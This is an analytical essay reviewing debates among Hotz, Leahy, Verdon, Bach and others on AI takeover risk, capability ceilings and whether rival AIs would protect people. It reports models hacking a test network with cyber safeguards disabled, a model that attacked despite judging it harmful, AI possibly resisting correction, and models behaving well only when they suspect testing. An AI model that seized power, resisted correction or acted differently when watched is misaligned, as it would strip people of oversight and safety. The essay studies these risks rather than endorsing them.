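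Patel expects progress to speed up sharply. He thinks AI that is good at AI research could make as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that researchers can't simply set AI to improve a score, because much of the work is defining a score that captures general ability and that the AI can't game. Patel replied that some good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how quickly it masters a new video game. He also argued that improvements in one area tend to help in others. For example, researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images too.

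Patel's reply is more convincing about AI models than about the world outside the lab. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes faster progress in models from its wider effects, which depend on deployment and adoption, and expresses doubt that smarter models would remove most of the barriers to deployment and adoption. Hotz made a similar point about scaling up.

Forecasts still vary widely. Erdil sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, an alignment researcher, sees a one in three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows development. These are personal judgements, but even Erdil's figure is too high to treat a hard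 takeoff as impossible.

The pace matters more because limited ability seems to be the main protection now. In its October 2026 review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models was low as of July. It attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also found the risk low, but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

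### Ceilings

Progress could also stop if intelligence has a maximum useful level. The philosophers Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith take the strongest position, defending the thesis that AGI is impossible in Aporia's *Debate*, where the discussion covers the difficulty of modelling complex systems. Developers didn't need a model of mathematical insight to train an AI that solved a Millennium Prize problem, so the lack of an adequate model of the human mind doesn't settle what training can produce.

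A more modest argument is that some things are too hard for anyone to predict, including a superintelligence. The physicist Stephen Wolfram uses the term "computational irreducibility" for processes whose outcome nobody can find without working through every step. Other systems magnify small errors. If the errors in a weather forecast doubled every day, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by only ten days.

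The same is true of people, however. The chicken farmer can't forecast next month's weather either, but he still controls the chickens. A limit on AI's abilities would protect people only if it were close to human level. In his debate with Bach, Leahy accepted that AI progress has limits, but he thought humanity would be in danger well before AI reached them, since even modestly superhuman AI could be enough.

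Language models learn from human writing, but that doesn't limit AI to what humans already know, because it has solved problems that no human had solved. This weakens one reason to expect a ceiling near human level. Before AI solved them, Hotz said GPT-4 didn't scare him because it repeats the internet "mushed around a little bit". He would worry more about an equally capable system that had taught itself without human examples, as DeepMind's MuZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. Leahy agreed that GPT-4 was not dangerous in itself.

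Hotz also thought people could beat computers at chess again if somebody trained a child in nothing but chess. Nobody has tried quite that, but many grandmasters have studied the game intensively since early childhood, and none of them can compete with the best programs, so in chess, at least, skill can go well beyond the human level.

Chess is an easy case for machines because the rules are fixed and both players can see the whole board. In politics or war, much depends on luck, secrets and other people's choices, so a brilliant planner may do only slightly better than a good one. AI has no comparable record of competing with people for power in those fields. The hundredfold smarter Hotz that Leahy imagines might win easily, or most of his extra intelligence might make little difference.

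## Whether rival AIs or shared aims would protect people

When Leahy said that Hotz would get his way if he were a hundred times smarter, Hotz replied that this would be true only if nobody else were. If everyone became a hundred times smarter, he argued, other people would thwart him as they do now.

Hotz gave the example of Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. He said an AI much smarter than people, if built today, would break into all of Azure and take its processors. But the attacker would get nothing if Azure also had a very powerful AI that checked its security with formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software does what its specification requires. Hotz concluded that power-seeking is a problem only in an AI far ahead of the others.

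He expected AIs to be about as inconsistent as people, with a thousand of them pulling society in every direction. If liberals decided to turn everyone into paperclips (the usual example of a pointless goal), he said, conservatives would strongly oppose it. Leahy answered that the AIs wouldn't have to agree on paperclips. Each could do something different, and none of those things had to include humans. Leahy went further in his debate with Bach, saying that superintelligences would be coherent enough to coordinate against humanity, according to a viewer's list of quotations under MLST's video.

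### Ten AIs and the rest of us

Suppose ten AIs each hold 9.9% of the world's power and humans hold the remaining 1%. No AI dominates, since any that tried would face nine equals. This is Hotz's balance of power, but people still have almost no say in what happens.

A weak party can still affect the outcome under some balances of power. If the AIs and humanity settled disputes by majority vote, weighted by power, humans would decide the outcome whenever the AIs split five against five. If each AI were equally likely to take either side, this would happen about a quarter of the time, and humanity would cast the deciding vote as often as any single AI. But this requires the AIs to hold votes and count humanity's. If they fight, or bargain according to strength, humanity's 1% of the power would give it very little influence.

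On the other hand, if ten AIs divided up the humans' 1%, each would gain only a tenth of a percentage point. A slight preference for leaving people alone might be enough to stop them, but Leahy worries that they wouldn't have one.

Ten may be a realistic number of distinct AI minds. Kokotajlo said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, "basically 10 minds" would decide almost everything. He added that "whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans". Hotz's thousand AIs would check one another only if they had different aims, and copies of one model probably wouldn't differ the way liberals and conservatives do.

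As a safeguard against concentration, Hotz proposed barring any organisation from acquiring 51% of the world's computing power, and said he might set the limit as low as 20%. Leahy thought this sensible if everyone had equally good software and attack was not much easier than defence. He doubted both conditions, and believed that more than a hundred organisations already had enough computing power to "break the world" with the right software. A 20% limit would also let five organisations own all the world's computing power, and it would not address an AI that has stopped obeying its owner.

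### A network with nobody guarding it

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) provides some evidence on the attacking side of the Azure example. Zero Energy is the hardest simulated company network the institute has built. It has stronger security controls than the network an AI first beat in April 2026, and its designers did not plant a way in. The two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every attempt.

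The testers had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions might not do the same. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result therefore resembles Hotz's undefended Azure on a far smaller scale, and does not show how an attacker would do against an AI defender.

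Defenders have some advantages because they can run the same model on their own network first, with full access to the code, and fix the flaws it finds. But they have to close every way in without breaking the service, while an attacker needs only one. Formal verification would help with flaws in the software it covers, though it wouldn't stop somebody from using a stolen password or correct a specification that left something out. The setup error weakens the test as a measure of the models, but real networks contain mistakes too.

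The failure of GPT-5.6 Sol seems more awkward for Hotz, who told Leahy that a tenfold advantage would not shift the balance of power much. On this network, one model never succeeded and another from the same company always did. A defender one model behind might therefore be in serious trouble, though the institute didn't pit the models against each other.

An AI that defended Azure perfectly would not necessarily protect people too. That would depend on the AI's goals or on Microsoft's instructions to it.

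### Verdon's case for competition

Verdon trusts competition for much the same reason as Hotz, because he fears central control. In diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a transcript of an online discussion, he says that people who want to slow technology down want to decide who gets what from a limited pie. If technology accelerates, he argues, they can't control it, because new developments "fork away" from the parts they hold. The theme recurs in *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, in which the physicist Stephen Hsu interviews him for a documentary. Two parts of that interview are titled "Accelerate or Die" and "Doomers Power Centralization".

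Little of Verdon's debate with Leahy bears directly on the capability gap. In the podcast version, Machine Learning Street Talk labels about five minutes as "AI discussion" before the conversation moves to war and global competition. The discussion of institutions and regulation lasts 36 minutes. Leahy spent much of the debate on other technologies, trying to find the limits of Verdon's faith in growth and competition.

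Leaded petrol was one example. Lead made engines run better but poisoned people who breathed the fumes. A driver who bought it got the whole benefit and a tiny share of the harm, so competition rewarded the companies that sold it, and governments eventually had to ban it. An AI company that skips a safety test similarly saves time while everyone shares the risk. Verdon could fairly reply that people noticed the harm from lead and corrected it. That took decades, though, and a smarter AI might resist correction, which lead could not do.

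Leahy also asked about false vacuum collapse. Empty space may not be in its most stable state. If so, a bubble of the stable state could spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Competition wouldn't protect people from a machine that could start this, because a single user could trigger it and nobody would survive to learn from the mistake. The example is a good test of whether Verdon's principle has exceptions, but it can't show that AI is one of them.

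Hotz had faced a version of it six months earlier, when Leahy described a universe-destroying device that anyone could build in a kitchen. Hotz said that in such a world we're dead no matter what. Leahy thought that if some of those worlds are survivable, people should instead work out what would save them there, because nothing they do matters in the hopeless ones. He believed large groups could agree not to build the device. Hotz thought only "some unbelievable degree of tyranny" could enforce such an agreement, and said he would rather die.

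Leahy used the F-16 fighter to test Verdon's position on openness. If Verdon wants to spread power by publishing technology, Leahy asked, should anyone be able to download the aircraft's designs? The example is weaker than it sounds, because most people have no means of building the aircraft. Bach made a similar point to The Inside View about nuclear weapons, whose basic design has long been public but which require plutonium that is hard to get. But a downloadable AI model is more like a finished aircraft than a blueprint, since anyone with enough computers can run it.

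Much then depends on whether AI favours attack or defence. Hotz said in his opening statement that encryption favours the defender and nuclear weapons favour the attacker, but with AI "it's unclear". If 1,000 people have a dangerous technology and each has a one in 1,000 chance of trying to cause a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one tries is about 63%. A defence that stops 99% of attempts cuts the chance of a catastrophe to about 1%. But if 100,000 people have the technology, the same defence leaves the chance at about 63%, so spreading a technology more widely is safe only if the defences improve to match.

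### Growth and what people value

Verdon and Leahy spent longer on whether growth is good in itself than on AI. That question matters to the balance of power because competition favours whatever grows, and looking after people takes resources that could go towards growth. Two AIs might start out equal, with one putting all its resources into growing by 10% a year and the other growing by 9% because it gives up a tenth of its growth to support humans. After a century, the first would be about two and a half times as large. If the second gave up only a hundredth of its growth, the first would end up about 10% larger, which might not matter much. Competition would therefore push people out quickly only if supporting them took up a large share of an AI's growth, or if a small lead let one AI take control of everything.

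Mowshowitz thought Verdon's more careful claims put him fairly close to Leahy, and that Verdon asked Leahy some excellent questions that lack good answers. He granted that some of Leahy's questions sounded like attempts to catch Verdon out, but thought they had a clear purpose. He was much harsher about Verdon's conduct afterwards, when Verdon accused Leahy on Twitter of calling for violence. Verdon was referring to a passage in which Leahy had said that society has to limit competition. Mowshowitz read the passage as an ordinary account of the state, which keeps the peace by reserving violence for itself.

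That account also raises a problem for Verdon. Companies compete on price and quality partly because the police would stop them from burning down each other's factories. If he expects rival superintelligences to compete as peacefully, he has to explain what would restrain them.

### Bach and the longest game

In his interview with The Inside View, Bach starts from the same problem, the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two parties gains by cheating the other, yet both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. One solution he gives is a regulator. For example, drivers pay taxes for police who may fine them for speeding, and on average everyone arrives sooner because fewer of them crash. His other solution is to repeat the game, so that anyone who cheats faces the consequences.

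Repeated encounters can make cooperation more rewarding than cheating. Suppose cooperation earns each side 3 points a round, mutual cheating earns each 1 point, and cheating a cooperator earns 5. If the victim never cooperates again, the cheater gets 5 points once and then 1 point a round. Cooperating earns more on average as long as the chance of another round is above one half. Bach therefore wants AI to play "the longest game", and asks how people would treat each other if they had to face one another for eternity.

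But repetition encourages cooperation because the victim can retaliate. If one side can't, the other can cheat and earn 5 points every round, however long the game lasts. Farmers, for example, have long exploited chickens, which can't retaliate. Repetition gives an AI a reason to cooperate with other AIs, and with people while it needs them, but no obvious reason to keep cooperating with people once it doesn't.

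Bach thinks long-lived agents should share a purpose, not just trade favours. He says AI should align itself with the best possible agent, the one that plans furthest ahead, which he calls God, following Thomas Aquinas. He thinks a sufficiently thoughtful AI could discover what such an agent would do. Such an agent would increase consciousness and complexity in the universe, and he expects it to reduce suffering, which he regards as a kind of friction.

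He gives a good example of kindness without repayment, though he wasn't talking about AI. He is a vegetarian who doesn't want cows to suffer, even though cows don't care whether he suffers. But he would eat them if he had to to survive, and he says he has no rational argument that would oblige anyone else to agree with him. A long view of the future evidently doesn't settle how the strong should treat the weak. Recognising the right answer may not be enough either, since Mythos 5 attacked even though it usually judged the attack harmful when asked about it separately.

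It is also unclear how much of humanity Bach's shared purpose would preserve. He calls people too "transient and egotistical" for AI to align with, and thinks it would be unethical to lock the world into its present state. Even in the best case, he expects people to evolve gradually into something they would no longer recognise or care about. Leahy wants his friends and family to stay alive, and an AI could serve Bach's purpose well without keeping them alive.

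The two men are closer on what will happen by default. Leahy told Bach that living alongside a kind AGI would be awesome, but added, "Unfortunately, I just think you don't get there by default." He said that someone has to work out how to build it, and "if you don't do that, you die, Joscha, you die". When The Inside View's interviewer read this out, Bach first replied that he expected to die within about 30 years anyway, then agreed that good AGI won't happen by magic. When asked, he also said that AI would not make the right decisions by default. He compared present systems to golems, the clay servants of Jewish legend, which carry out the script under their tongue even when it is the wrong one.

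Bach's first reply is a poor answer to Leahy, because the death of one man is very different from the death of everyone, including his children. In the rest of his response, Bach proposes building small conscious AIs, perhaps no cleverer than cats, under safety rules like those in biotechnology, and studying how an AI could come to share purposes with people. He calls this the most important AI safety research in the world, and says nobody is doing it. Leahy would probably welcome the results, but he thinks the work has to be finished before someone builds a superintelligence. Bach sees no evidence that delaying a technology has ever improved anything.

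### Hotz's offer of friendship

Hotz promised to treat his AIs as equals, let them be free and lobby for their rights. He imagined telling one, "You could kill me man if you really want to, but like, why?" He thought an AI would want to exploit or kill him only if he held it back, and that people who try to keep AI in a box will make it hate them.

Leahy replied that Hotz would be holding it back just by needing food and space. Hotz said he could fend for himself and would be ready to die on the day he couldn't. Leahy called this consistent and said he respected it.

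Hotz's plan is less useful to everyone else. One man living off the grid may have nothing that an AI wants, but eight billion people occupy a lot of land and use a lot of energy. The plan also addresses resentment, while Leahy was mostly worried about indifference. Being kind to an AI works if it responds to kindness, as people usually do because of how they evolved and grew up. A model trained on human writing might too. Leahy expected that an AI would not care how nice anyone was to it unless its makers had solved the hard technical problem of giving it such feelings. He said that if Hotz could tell him how to do that, the problem would be solved and they could talk about accelerating again.

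Hotz's only plan was to be nice, treat the AI as an equal "and hope for the best". He conceded that he couldn't stop an AI from betraying him if it decided that was a good move.

### Whether good behaviour would last

Today's models mostly treat people well, which neither Hotz nor Leahy could have known in 2023. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed in November 2026 about how much this matters. Patel, who hosted the discussion, said an important crux between them was how well future AIs that far outnumber and outthink humans would treat people, and how relevant it is that current ones seem "pretty nice".

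Kokotajlo thinks misaligned AIs will probably be in charge within a couple of years unless AI companies slow down substantially. But he corrected Patel's claim that he expected everyone to be dead by then. People could lose control to AIs without dying, and whether they survive could depend on how much of the present models' good conduct carries over.

Patel also asked Hotz and Bach whether superintelligence would be like descendants or invaders, and both lean towards descendants. Hotz imagined telling an AI that he was its father, and Bach talks about "mind children". The comparison has some merit, because developers reward models for helping people. If each generation of models helps to train the next, good habits could pass down, as they sometimes do in families.

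Bad habits could pass down in the same way. Good conduct in a weak model is also limited evidence about a strong one. If a model does nothing harmful in 1,000 tests, its true rate of harm in similar situations could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence), or about 3,000 harmful acts per million situations. The tests are weaker evidence about situations unlike them, and weaker still if the model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested. No model has yet been able to do without people and known that it could, which is the situation that matters most here.
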